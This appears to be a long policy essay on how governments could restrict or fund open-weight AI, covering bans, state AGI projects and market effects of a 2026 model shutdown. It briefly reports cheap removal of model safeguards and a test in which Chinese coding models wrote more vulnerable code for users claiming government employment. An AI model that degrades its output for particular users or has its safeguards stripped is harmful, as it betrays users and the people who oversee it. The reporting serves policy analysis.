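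### Sites that host weights

A finished model is easiest to find and download from a well-known site. Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. A government could require the site to check uploads against a list of banned models, remove any matches and identify the people who posted them. Since American export rules exclude most published material, the US government would first need a new rule or law.

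Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face, The Next Web reported. If one company designs most AI chips and owns the main site for open models, a government can put pressure on both businesses through the same managers. But Nvidia has a reason to resist, since people who run downloaded models need chips.

Removing a model from Hugging Face would make it harder for casual users to find, but anyone with a copy could post it on a foreign site or share it directly. A site can also compare a file's digital fingerprint with those of banned models, but this check is easy to defeat because changing a single weight produces a different fingerprint and leaves the model working just as well.

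### Companies that run open models for others

Many people use open models through companies that run them on their own servers. Inspectors could check which models these companies offer and order them to withdraw any that are banned. A company could comply within hours, and its customers would lose access.

Enforcing a ban through the companies that run models would work best for large models. Marin's 535 billion parameters would take up about 268 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, while a good home graphics card has 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory. Most people who wanted to use a banned model of this size would need a company to run it for them. But free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run small models at home, where no company can see what they ask.

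Gomes argues that restrictions can make AI use harder to supervise, because people move from services that keep records to private computers, foreign providers and smuggled chips. He cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The survey shows that employees ignore a workplace ban when the tools are easy to access, but it is weak evidence about a ban with criminal penalties. His argument is stronger for small models, which people can easily run themselves.

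The MIRI draft would let companies keep running existing models in monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues think a ban on training is enough only while existing models can't cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research. If someone published a model that could do either, governments would also have to control who runs it, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

### Researchers and what they publish

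A government could also act against individuals. Under the treaty, each country would have an agency to keep in touch with researchers, explain what they may not study and punish those who break the rules. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics and track their employment.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. Governments could plausibly track a group that size. But open projects can also draw on the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences and the millions or tens of millions who have basic technical knowledge of AI. Marin's contributors would be fairly easy to identify because they work in public, but contributors to a project that expected prosecution could use false names.

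The treaty would restrict research as well as training because better methods reduce the computation needed to train an equally capable model. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, so anyone could train it without approval.

The restricted topics include better ways to train general-purpose models, more efficient AI chips, and distributed training that could escape monitoring. An international body would decide which research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching, hosting or publishing prohibited research. Publishing Lidin and colleagues' paper on Covenant-72B could be illegal, even if nobody used its method to train a model above the cap.

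These rules would be harder on open communities than the compute limits would, because a public project can't keep its methods private. The rules could also extend to other approaches to AI that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, so they might cover OpenCog, even though it trains no large models.

Scher and colleagues cite the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the US government stop people who apply for a patent from publishing or using their invention. Officials learn about those inventions from the applications, but an open project can post a new method online without telling any official. People who have read it will still know the method even if the author is punished. An American ban on publication would also face the free-speech challenges described earlier.

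Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor data centres. They think a private company in sole control of superintelligence would be a greater danger to freedom. Open developers may fear both, and many publish their work so that neither a government nor a company can control it.

### Can anyone police software?

Opponents of a ban often argue that governments can't police software because people can copy it without limit and send it anywhere. Supporters reply that training a large model takes thousands of expensive chips, a lot of electricity and a building to house them. Which side is right depends largely on where the government sets the cap.

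The table combines Scher and colleagues' views on finding data centres with the time each centre would need to reach two possible caps. It uses their assumption that the chips run at half their maximum speed with 8-bit numbers.

| H100s at one site | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | How hard the site is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Very hard |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Hard |
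| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 4 months | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |

A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would be fairly practical to enforce. A secret project would need about 10,000 chips for four months to exceed it, and intelligence agencies can probably find a site that large. A cap of 10²⁴ is much harder to enforce because a project could exceed it in the same time with 100 hidden chips. The stricter cap would ban many more open projects, but those that ignored it would be harder to detect.

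A ban gets harder to enforce as training becomes more efficient. As Epoch AI points out, regulators who rely on finding large data centres can't control models small enough to train without one. A government could lower its cap each year to keep up, but it would have to search for ever smaller groups of chips.

Still, a ban doesn't have to catch everyone to slow open development. Most researchers want a legal job, and donors and cloud companies would avoid a banned project. A hidden group could continue, but it would struggle to find new contributors, chips and money. If only one country banned such work, the ban might just push it abroad.

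### Copies that already exist

A ban can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models from before mid-2025 that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Developers have released the weights of many of them, and the draft treaty contains no measures to stop people from using those copies.

The treaty would instead limit how much people could improve existing open models. Its cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training would prevent a company from turning an old open model into a much stronger one, but it would still allow ordinary fine-tuning and distillation. The DeepSeek-R1 distillation in the earlier examples would take less than a tenth of the computation that needs approval.

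The cap also leaves people free to remove a model's safeguards, which cost researchers less than $0.20 in one experiment that Gomes cites.

A government that wants to keep a dangerous model out of circulation has to act before anyone publishes it. If it banned large training runs, open communities could keep using and fine-tuning the models they already have. But they would no longer get stronger ones from companies that obeyed the ban, and projects like Marin could no longer legally train their own.

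## Government developers and government-funded open models

State developers are usually less restricted than companies or volunteers. A government that bans large training runs can still train large models itself. Most AI laws apply to models that someone sells or releases, and an intelligence agency that builds a model for its own analysts does neither. Legislators also tend to exclude defence and national security from these laws. Where a law does cover an agency, another part of the same government usually has to enforce it.

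### European exclusions for defence and research

The EU's AI Act covers public bodies as well as companies. A police force that builds a face recognition system has to follow the Act's rules, as a private supplier would. But Article 2 excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it covers a private contractor's work for an army as well as the army's own.

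The Act's exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for military purposes. If a company sells the same system to an army and a hospital, the Act applies to the hospital's version. An open-weight release can hardly qualify for the exclusion, because a developer who lets everyone download a model can't claim that all its uses are military.

Article 2 also excludes systems and models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. It separately excludes research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A university can therefore train a model of any size and study it privately. It may lose this protection if it publishes the weights, because others can then use the model for any purpose.

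The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must apply its rules to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but have more freedom in how they deal with other companies. A welfare office that uses AI to detect fraud could therefore face stricter rules than a start-up.

However, the convention doesn't cover national defence, and countries don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. It also doesn't cover research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government AGI project would probably count as defence or national security, so the convention would do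 little to restrain it.

### Federal agencies and contractors in American law

The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the U.S. House, defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". A federal agency that trains a model for its own use could argue that it isn't operating in commerce. It also has no sales, so it would be unlikely to meet the revenue tests for the heavier duties. American courts generally assume that a word such as "person" in a statute doesn't include the government unless Congress indicates otherwise, and they might read "entity" the same way.

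The bill also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. This exclusion affects companies too. A company that sells the military a model that can break into computer networks, for example, would have to consider the risk that the model escapes its control, but not the risk from the military's lawful use of it. New York's law has the same exclusion, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

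Contractors are harder to classify than agencies. They run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, and the federal bill's definition of a frontier developer has no exemption for them. If the contractor that runs Los Alamos trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the contractor might be a frontier developer even though the government owned the computer.

State laws have even less effect on federal projects. Under the US Constitution, a state can't regulate a federal agency without permission from Congress, so New York couldn't demand a transparency report from the National Security Agency. A state can still usually regulate a federal contractor if it treats the contractor like any other company.

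According to Morrison Foerster, New York's amended RAISE Act exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research and the Empire AI Consortium, a computing partnership of New York universities that the state helps fund. California's law has no academic exemption.

Agencies face some limits from within the government. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test and monitor AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, but it exempted national security systems. Congress can also cut budgets and hold hearings, though hearings can expose a project that officials want to hide only if someone in Congress knows to ask about it. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to examine how federal agencies use AI for surveillance.

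### Four ways to run a state project

A government that wants its own AGI can build it in a public laboratory, pay companies to build it, set up a joint body with them, or take them over. The choice affects who controls the weights and whether outsiders can use them.

| Form | Who does the work | How the government controls it | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | Public employees, or a contractor that runs the site | Budgets, orders and secrecy rules | Officials decide whether to publish them |
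| Contract | Private companies | Contract terms and its power as a large customer | The contract decides who may hold or publish them |
| Public-private body | Staff from both sides | Seats on the board and shared funding | The founding agreement decides |
| Takeover | Mostly the company's existing staff | Ownership | The government gets any unpublished weights but can't recall published ones |

Real projects mix these forms. The US government owned the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, but the University of California ran its Los Alamos laboratory and private companies built and operated its main factories.

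Contracts can give a government a lot of control without ownership. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes this arrangement for American arms manufacturers. The government is their main customer, places its own staff in their factories and decides which foreigners may see their technology. It can also block foreign investors from buying a controlling stake and, under the Defense Production Act, make companies fill its orders first.

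AI companies depend less on government contracts, so they can resist government pressure more easily. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. When the government later excluded Anthropic from its contracts, the company still had its commercial customers.

Officials can also influence a company without a contract. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an essay from March 2025, describes a scenario in which a few officials visit each leading laboratory and politely ask to follow its progress. Existing laws on military technology might make it risky to refuse. The essay's author admits having no expertise in government or law, but the general point is supported by events in June 2026, when a single letter from the Commerce Department to Anthropic was enough to take two models offline.

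### What exists at the end of 2026

Bostrom wrote in June 2025 that no national government was publicly known to run a frontier AGI project. The closest the United States has come since then is probably the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, and to use them to train scientific models and AI agents that can plan and run experiments.

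The Genesis Mission combines a government laboratory with partnerships, and in December 2025 the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The mission's official purpose is scientific discovery in fields such as fusion energy and new materials, but AI agents that can do research by themselves could also help to build AGI. The executive order behind the mission calls for rules on security, intellectual property and trade secrets, and it doesn't require the department to publish the models' weights.

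Despite its name, the Super Intelligence Force has the task of advising on other people's models, not training one. Its recommendations on oversight could include a government project.

China's best-known models come from companies, with support from the state. Local governments subsidise computing power, and state funds invest in chipmakers and AI start-ups. A national plan from August 2025 promotes AI across the economy and supports open-source communities. The Manhattan Institute attributes China's growing strength in open-weight models partly to state subsidies, but companies such as Alibaba also have commercial reasons to publish them.

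Some Chinese state-backed laboratories release their work openly. The Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes the weights of its InternLM models, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has released models and datasets. Chinese military projects are much harder to see from outside. Public information isn't enough to determine whether the Chinese state, or any other, has a secret AGI project.

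### Would governments keep AGI to themselves?

*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that governments will probably pursue AGI and try to stop others from building it. A system that invents weapons faster than people can would threaten every country without one. If it could also improve itself, the first country to have it might stay ahead permanently. The essay predicts that national security officials will recognise this before elected politicians do.

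The United States and China might also cooperate against everyone else. The essay compares this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the nuclear powers kept their weapons while most other countries agreed not to build any. The two governments could offer to share the medicines and other civilian products that AGI helped create. They would also exclude open-source developers, since a published model would give every other country the same abilities.

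The main objection is that governments may fail to exclude anyone. By the essay's own account, they greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, had moderate success with missiles, and failed to control cryptography. Governments have a better chance of controlling the training of frontier models, which is more like a nuclear programme, than the copying of published weights, which resemble cryptography.

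Many people fear what a government with sole control of AGI would do. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman, the vice president, didn't learn of it until he became president. AGI could make such concentrated control more dangerous because it could do the work of police, soldiers, intelligence analysts and propagandists. A leader who wants to seize power today needs many of these people to cooperate, but might need very few with AGI.

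Grogan thinks public and government AI have already begun to separate. He describes a classified branch of AI, built on different data and governed by different rules, whose abilities the public can't measure. This is plausible, given how governments treat other military technology. But he calls the split permanent, which is hard to support when the evidence is secret.

People who favour government control can reply that spreading AGI widely is also dangerous, because each additional developer is another chance for someone to misuse a powerful system or lose control of it. They can also argue that a company with sole control might be worse than an elected government, because voters can't remove the company's managers. The disagreement is about whether one powerful owner is more dangerous than many less accountable ones. The essay doesn't reach a firm answer, and raises the concern that government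 control would also turn competition between companies into a race between hostile states.

### Bostrom's open global investment

Bostrom proposes a different way to spread power over AGI. In his "open global investment" model, private companies would develop it under government regulation, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. He thinks rivals would be less hostile to an American AGI company if they owned part of it. Wealthy and powerful shareholders would also have a reason to defend the company against a government takeover.

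In the most detailed version, a single American company, "AGI Corp", would lead development. Anyone could buy ordinary shares with one vote each. Other shares would carry 10 or 1,000 votes, and some of these might go only to founders or to citizens of countries that accept a common set of AI rules. A rival such as China could own up to perhaps 20% of it. The US government could still block unsafe products, but would promise not to nationalise the company or tax away its profits.

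Bostrom argues that this would be fairer to the world than an American government project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one person has everything.

Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. If they owned the whole project in equal shares and everyone else owned nothing, B would be ½ × 0.042 = 0.021, and the coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for global share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92, so open investment would be slightly less unequal.

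The comparison is rough. Bostrom had no direct data on global share ownership, so he inferred it from wealth figures. The calculation also treats every share as equal, although a founder whose shares carry 1,000 votes each would have far more influence than an ordinary investor. Bostrom acknowledges that the poorest people own no shares, but replies that they would have even less influence over a secret American project, and that charities or their governments could invest for them.

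A more serious objection is that the promises might not last. If AGI became decisive for national security, the US government would have a strong reason to break them and keep the technology from foreigners, even those who owned shares in the company. Bostrom expects rivals to keep their own projects for this reason. He suggests placing some of the company's data centres abroad, so that other governments could seize them if the United States broke its word. The United States would then lose more by taking over the company, but more governments would have a chance to steal the weights.

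Open investment is very different from open source. Shareholders get profits and votes, but nobody outside the company gets the weights. The single-company version could harm open projects, because governments might restrict competitors' access to advanced chips to help AGI Corp, and the company could buy rivals without antitrust problems. Bostrom doesn't choose between this version and one with several competing companies. The multi-company version is closer to the present market and would leave more room for companies that publish weights.

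### Agencies that run open-weight models

Governments also use open-weight models. An agency can copy the weights onto a network with no internet connection, then use the model on secret documents without sending them to a supplier. It can also fine-tune the model on its own data, and no supplier can later withdraw the model.

Meta's Llama licence prohibited military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. Closed models can also run on isolated networks if their developer agrees. In January 2025 OpenAI arranged to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, which gave the laboratory a more capable model than it could have downloaded.

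Running a downloaded model on an isolated network stops it from sending secrets abroad, but programmers may still copy any faulty code it writes into important systems. The Manhattan Institute cites a June 2026 test by Booz Allen, a government contractor, in which three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. The Institute adds that there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor.

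Open communities usually get little in return when agencies use their models this way. Common open licences don't require users to share their improvements, and an agency that has fine-tuned a model on secret data can't publish the new weights without risking leaking that data. Open communities can, however, benefit from public research funding.

### Public money for fully open models

Some of the most open models exist because governments paid for the computing. French public research bodies gave BLOOM's developers a grant of supercomputer time worth about €3 million. Switzerland's universities trained Apertus on a national supercomputer and released it in September 2025. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula. That is 17 times as much as BLOOM's training took, but a sixteenth of the American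 threshold.

In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, to build fully open models for scientists. The foundation's share was $75 million. Even the whole amount is less than a third of what Grogan estimates OpenAI spent on training GPT-4.5. Public grants this size can fund good research models, but not a competitor to the best closed ones.

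Governments can also provide computing power for many projects to share. A House discussion draft would write the National AI Research Resource into law, FedScoop reported. This programme, run by the National Science Foundation, would provide data, training and other resources to public and private developers. California's SB 53 set up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, according to ML Strategies. The law also imposes duties on large developers, but it may help smaller ones if the state pays to build the cluster.

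### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a House bill, would have the Commerce Department promote American open models. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced it on 27 August 2026, as PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* records. A subcommittee approved it five days later and sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before January 2027, a member will have to introduce it again in a House that Democrats control.

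The department would identify what stops people from adopting American open models and work with companies and start-ups to remove those barriers, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), a statement from Evans's office. It would also publish assessments of leading models from "foreign adversaries", covering data security, censorship, safeguards and whether the models help with weapons, and compare their cost and performance with those of American models. The statement doesn't mention grants or computing time, which volunteer projects need most.

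To qualify for support, a model would have to come from "U.S. persons". This requirement suits Meta or the Allen Institute better than an international volunteer project. BLOOM's contributors came from dozens of countries, and a similar project might struggle to show that it was American.

China's state-run Global Times objects to the bill in *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, calling it a double standard to promote American open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. The newspaper has an obvious interest in defending Chinese models, and test results like Booz Allen's give the department a good reason to examine them. But the criticism is partly fair, because an American open model can also write faulty code or help someone build a weapon. Users would learn more if the department ran the same risk assessments on both.

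### Antitrust protection in return for open weights

The Manhattan Institute's proposal would let large laboratories cooperate on security if they release open-weight models on a schedule. This would get companies to publish models without public money.

The Institute wants American models released on a schedule because developers can't plan around occasional releases. Hugging Face found that Chinese open-weight models made up 41% of downloads on its site in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese models had one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American models. Regular American releases would also lower prices, because any company with servers could offer the same model and would have to compete on price.

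Choosing which models to release is difficult because each would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and old or weak enough for the laboratory to keep its advantage. The Institute believes such models exist but concedes that the range is narrow. It would get narrower if Chinese models kept improving, since American companies would then have to publish something closer to their best. Companies given antitrust protection to discuss security could also use their meetings to agree on prices or delay releases, unless the law limited what they could discuss.

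### Recombinant DNA and rules attached to funding

A government can regulate research by attaching rules to its funding, and American biologists have worked under such rules since the 1970s. In 1974, soon after scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, some of them called for a pause on the riskiest experiments because they feared creating new diseases by accident. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that prohibited some experiments and required others to take place in specially sealed laboratories.

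The NIH guidelines were a condition of funding, so a university that broke them could lose its grants, but they did not bind companies without NIH money. Congress considered bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have applied the rules to industry, but passed none. Companies mostly complied voluntarily, and the NIH later set up a procedure to review their plans while protecting their trade secrets. A few local governments went further. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, including companies.

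Today's AI laws mostly put duties on large companies and tend to exempt academic and government work. If the United States instead regulated AI research through conditions on grants, the Allen Institute and universities that use publicly funded computers would have to comply. Companies with no public funding and volunteers who paid for their own chips could ignore the rules.

Conditions on public funding worked fairly well for recombinant DNA because universities with public grants did most of the early research. Private companies now do most frontier AI research, so the same approach would miss most of the largest training runs while restricting many of the developers who publish their data and code as well as their weights.

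## Where research goes when only some developers are restricted

A rule that restricts only some developers may move AI research to the others. Chinese companies could continue work that American companies have to stop, and volunteers could build on whatever the Chinese companies publish. How much moves depends partly on whether open developers can make progress without new closed models to copy. Researchers argued about this long before any country had a law on advanced AI. The Anthropic shutdown of June 2026 provides some evidence on the question.

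### Goertzel and Pitt's case against a ban

In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt argued that governments probably wouldn't ban AGI research, and that a ban would fail if they tried. They considered a ban before and after an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that convinces the public and politicians that useful human-level AGI could arrive fairly soon. The name refers to the Soviet satellite that set off the space race in 1957.

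They argued that before such a moment, a government couldn't write a workable ban. AGI research produces useful products along the way, and no clear rule separates those products from steps towards AGI. They asked how intelligent a call centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot would have to be before the government banned it. A ban broad enough to stop AGI would also cover software that banks, armies and search engines use every day. It would also be hard to enforce, because a programmer at a hedge fund could quietly replace an approved statistical method with a better learning algorithm. Other countries would speed up their own research to gain an economic advantage.

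Goertzel and Pitt argued that a first breakthrough, or "Sputnik moment," would show everyone the value of AGI. Some countries might then ban it because of the risks, but others would continue, and the technology would advance faster than diplomats could negotiate a treaty. They thought countries might have time to agree on controls like those for nuclear weapons if progress stalled after the breakthrough. Even then, countries would struggle to discover a secret AGI project, whereas they can detect each other's nuclear tests from far away.

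They thought a failed ban could be more dangerous than no ban. It would slow research somewhat, but also move it from cooperative developed countries to "rogue nations", whose researchers might care less about safety. The nearest precedent they found was nuclear power, which governments did slow down. But nuclear power belongs to one industry, is easy to define and has immediate risks, while AI has uses in almost every industry.

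Goertzel and Pitt were developing OpenCog, so they had a stake in keeping AGI research like theirs legal. They recommended building AGI before computing power became so plentiful that less ethical groups could build it by brute force.

### Hibbard's case for regulation

Hibbard also thought a ban would fail, but he believed governments had to regulate AGI. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by wealthy organisations rather than on researchers' desktops. Companies would design their AIs to make profits, and governments would design theirs to gain political and military power. Hibbard thought only regulation, backed by a strong public movement, could make them protect everyone else. He compared such regulation with safety rules for cars and household chemicals.

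Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) challenged Hibbard to name a specific regulation that a government could enforce. Hibbard's reply, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), proposed that any machine able to learn and to do at least N operations per second must start with human happiness as its only goal. He guessed that N might be 10¹⁵. Ordinary uses above the limit could get an exemption after an inspection.

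Hibbard described two ways to enforce the rule. Under the stricter one, only a government project could build such machines, with help from contractors. Under the other, private projects could also get licences, but inspectors would join their design teams and the designers would have to prove that they complied. Powerful chips would stop working in large clusters that had no inspection certificate, and the police would recruit informers to find illegal projects.

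The limit in this proposal is outdated. By the estimate in the MIRI treaty, a single Nvidia H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, enough to reach it. It is also unclear how an inspector could confirm that a machine had only one goal. But Hibbard anticipated much of the later debate, including compute thresholds, chip controls and licences. His embedded inspectors resemble the licensed verifiers who would continuously assess the largest developers under the FRONTIER Act.

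Hibbard wanted both regulation and open designs. He recognised that openness could help malicious people, but argued in *Open Source AI* that well-meaning developers with more resources would stay ahead and use their own AIs to stop harmful ones. This argument only works if the well-meaning developers keep their lead, and a rule that slowed only them would shrink it.

In *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (2008), Hibbard warned that a ban could provoke a backlash that left everyone free to experiment, and he preferred a "middle path of regulated development". In the *Muehlhauser Hibbard dialogue on AGI* (2012), he said it would be impossible even to slow AI down, because businesses, armies and medical researchers all wanted it. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, replied that it would be very difficult but not impossible, because a few people did the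 most promising work and persuading them to stop might delay key ideas by years or decades. Persuading enough people would be harder now that the leading companies employ thousands of technical staff.

### How the predictions have held up

Legislators have partly solved the problem of defining AGI by regulating according to the computation used in training. California only has to decide whether a developer used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, not whether its chatbot is a step towards AGI. Legislators who try to ban an ability still have to define it. The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act have described superintelligence in two ways, and only one clearly includes AGI.

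Goertzel and Pitt were right that AI's economic value would make governments reluctant to ban it. The United States, the European Union and China still allowed AGI research at the end of 2026. The American federal government mostly used voluntary agreements, and its order against Anthropic covered two models and lasted 18 days. But three American states passed binding laws for frontier developers, so AI's economic value has not prevented the kind of regulation that Hibbard wanted.

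Goertzel and Pitt's prediction that other countries would continue has also held up. Chinese companies kept releasing strong models while the United States restricted their access to chips. Gomes treats DeepSeek-R1 as evidence that such controls alone can't prevent capable models. The controls may still have slowed Chinese developers. Goertzel and Pitt didn't consider that a government could slow its own companies and limit foreign rivals' chips at the same time.

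Large secret projects are probably easier to find than they expected, because frontier training now takes thousands of chips. Their objection remains strong for research on better methods, which a small team can often do on a few machines.

It is much less clear that a failed ban would move work to less careful people. Z.ai gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3, while models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were testing got into outside systems. But work that moved to open developers would lose the monitoring that closed companies can do, even if those developers were just as careful.

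### A six-month delay for closed companies

A rule that restricts only some developers could change who leads. Suppose closed models are four months ahead of open ones, as Epoch AI estimated for early 2026, and a law makes closed companies stop all development for six months. If open developers continue at their normal speed, they catch up after four months and are two months ahead when the pause ends.

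This assumes that open and closed developers progress independently, but open developers who distil closed models would have nothing new to copy during the delay. Let L be the original lag and D the length of the delay, both in months, and let s be the open developers' speed without new closed models, as a share of their normal speed.

If they slow down as soon as the delay starts, their lead at the end is:

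sD − L

This could happen if closed companies also stopped selling their existing models. If those models stay on sale, open developers can keep distilling them and may slow down only after they catch up. For a delay longer than the lag, their lead is then:

s(D − L)

| Speed without new closed models | If they slow down at once | If they slow down after catching up |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (s = 1) | Open models 2 months ahead | Open models 2 months ahead |
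| Half (s = ½) | Closed models 1 month ahead | Open models 1 month ahead |
| None (s = 0) | Closed models 4 months ahead | Level |

Nobody has measured s. It is probably above zero, because open developers also do their own research, and below one for those that rely heavily on distillation.

The length of the delay matters as much as its side effects. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is much shorter than six months. Even if the wait stopped all of a company's progress for three months, closed models would still be a month ahead of those from fully independent open developers.

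The result also changes if the law delays only releases, because closed companies could keep working in private for six months and then publish everything they had learned. Open models would lead the public market for two months, then fall four months behind again.

Companies such as Z.ai and DeepSeek would gain most directly in this example, and volunteers would gain mainly by fine-tuning those companies' weights. If an American law delayed every large developer instead of only closed ones, it would delay Meta's open models too, and the main beneficiaries would be abroad.

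### Did users switch to open models in June?

When Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, their users needed alternatives, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 within days. Shen (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that businesses around the world were reconsidering their dependence on American technology.

Some experts said the American restrictions had increased demand for GLM-5.2, according to Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). It quotes Brian Tse of Concordia AI, who said developers saw a growing risk in relying only on closed American models. Concordia has since worked with Z.ai. Opinions like this can't show how many people switched.

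Better evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to models from many companies. The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) gives each company's weekly share of the tokens that users sent. The table combines the shares of four other Chinese companies known for open-weight models: DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent.

| Share of tokens | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
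|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Four other Chinese companies | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All five Chinese companies | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

Anthropic released Fable 5 and shut it off in the second of these weeks. The five Chinese companies' combined share fell slightly, so Z.ai seems to have gained mainly at the expense of other Chinese developers, although the blog post concludes that Z.ai's GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost. Anthropic's loss also looks smaller, 1.5 percentage points instead of 3.1, when the comparison starts the week before the release.

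The daily figures also suggest that the new model mattered more than the shutdown. For three days after 12 June, Fable 5 was unavailable and GLM-5.2 wasn't yet on OpenRouter. Traffic to the older GLM-5.1 fell during those days, from about 63 billion tokens a day to between 36 and 50 billion, although two of them were at a weekend. Traffic to GLM models jumped to 262 billion on 16 June, when GLM-5.2 appeared. (The figures aren't entirely consistent, since 63 billion tokens a day would have been nearly 2% of the total, not zero.)

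Strong Chinese models have attracted users without any American shutdown. The blog post cites a RAND estimate that Chinese models' global market share rose from 3% to 13% within two months of DeepSeek-R1's release. The South Korean news site OhmyNews reported in *오픈AI와 구글의 굴욕, 미국은 앤트로픽만 남았다* (2026) that Anthropic's share on OpenRouter fell from 29.1% to 13.3% over the year to July 2026, and named low prices and free offers among the causes.

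OpenRouter is also a poor guide to the whole market. Anthropic still received more than half of the money users spent there, because its tokens cost so much more. Tunguz, an investor who analyses OpenRouter's data, notes that open models still do only a fraction of all AI work.

Businesses still chose models partly on price after the government lifted the order. Channel 24's *Пользователи массово отказываются от лучших продуктов Anthropic в пользу дешевых аналогов* describes data that the payments firm Ramp collected on spending by 70,000 American companies. Fable 5 levelled off at 11% of these companies' spending on Anthropic's tools. They kept it for their hardest tasks and used older Anthropic models or Chinese open models for routine work.

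Many users may not have needed to leave Anthropic. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used the shutdown as a natural experiment, with programmers who used the older Claude Opus 4.8 throughout as the control group. It found that better test scores didn't lead to more completed work. If that is right, a programmer who lost Fable 5 could go back to Opus 4.8 and get about as much done. The study covers only Anthropic's programming tool, so it can't measure how many people moved to other companies.

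Switching to downloaded weights takes more effort. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that a customer needs chips, specialist staff and ways to test and monitor the model, so only a small part of the market can run it themselves. Others can pay a company to run the weights for them.

The evidence for a shift to open models in June is therefore weak, though a longer shutdown might have caused a larger shift. We also can't learn much from the episode about where research would go, because the order limited access to two finished models and didn't stop Anthropic from developing new ones.

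### Rules against Chinese open models

Some proposed rules would treat open models differently depending on where they come from. In November 2026, the Trump administration was considering requiring American companies to disclose on their websites any use of Chinese AI models, according to three people cited in a Reuters report published by the Hindustan Times. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

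The plan would discourage companies from using Chinese models but wouldn't forbid it. Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that it uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Airbnb says it mostly uses American models, and that American providers run the few Chinese ones it uses. The reported plan concerns companies, so a hobbyist could probably keep using Qwen without telling anyone.

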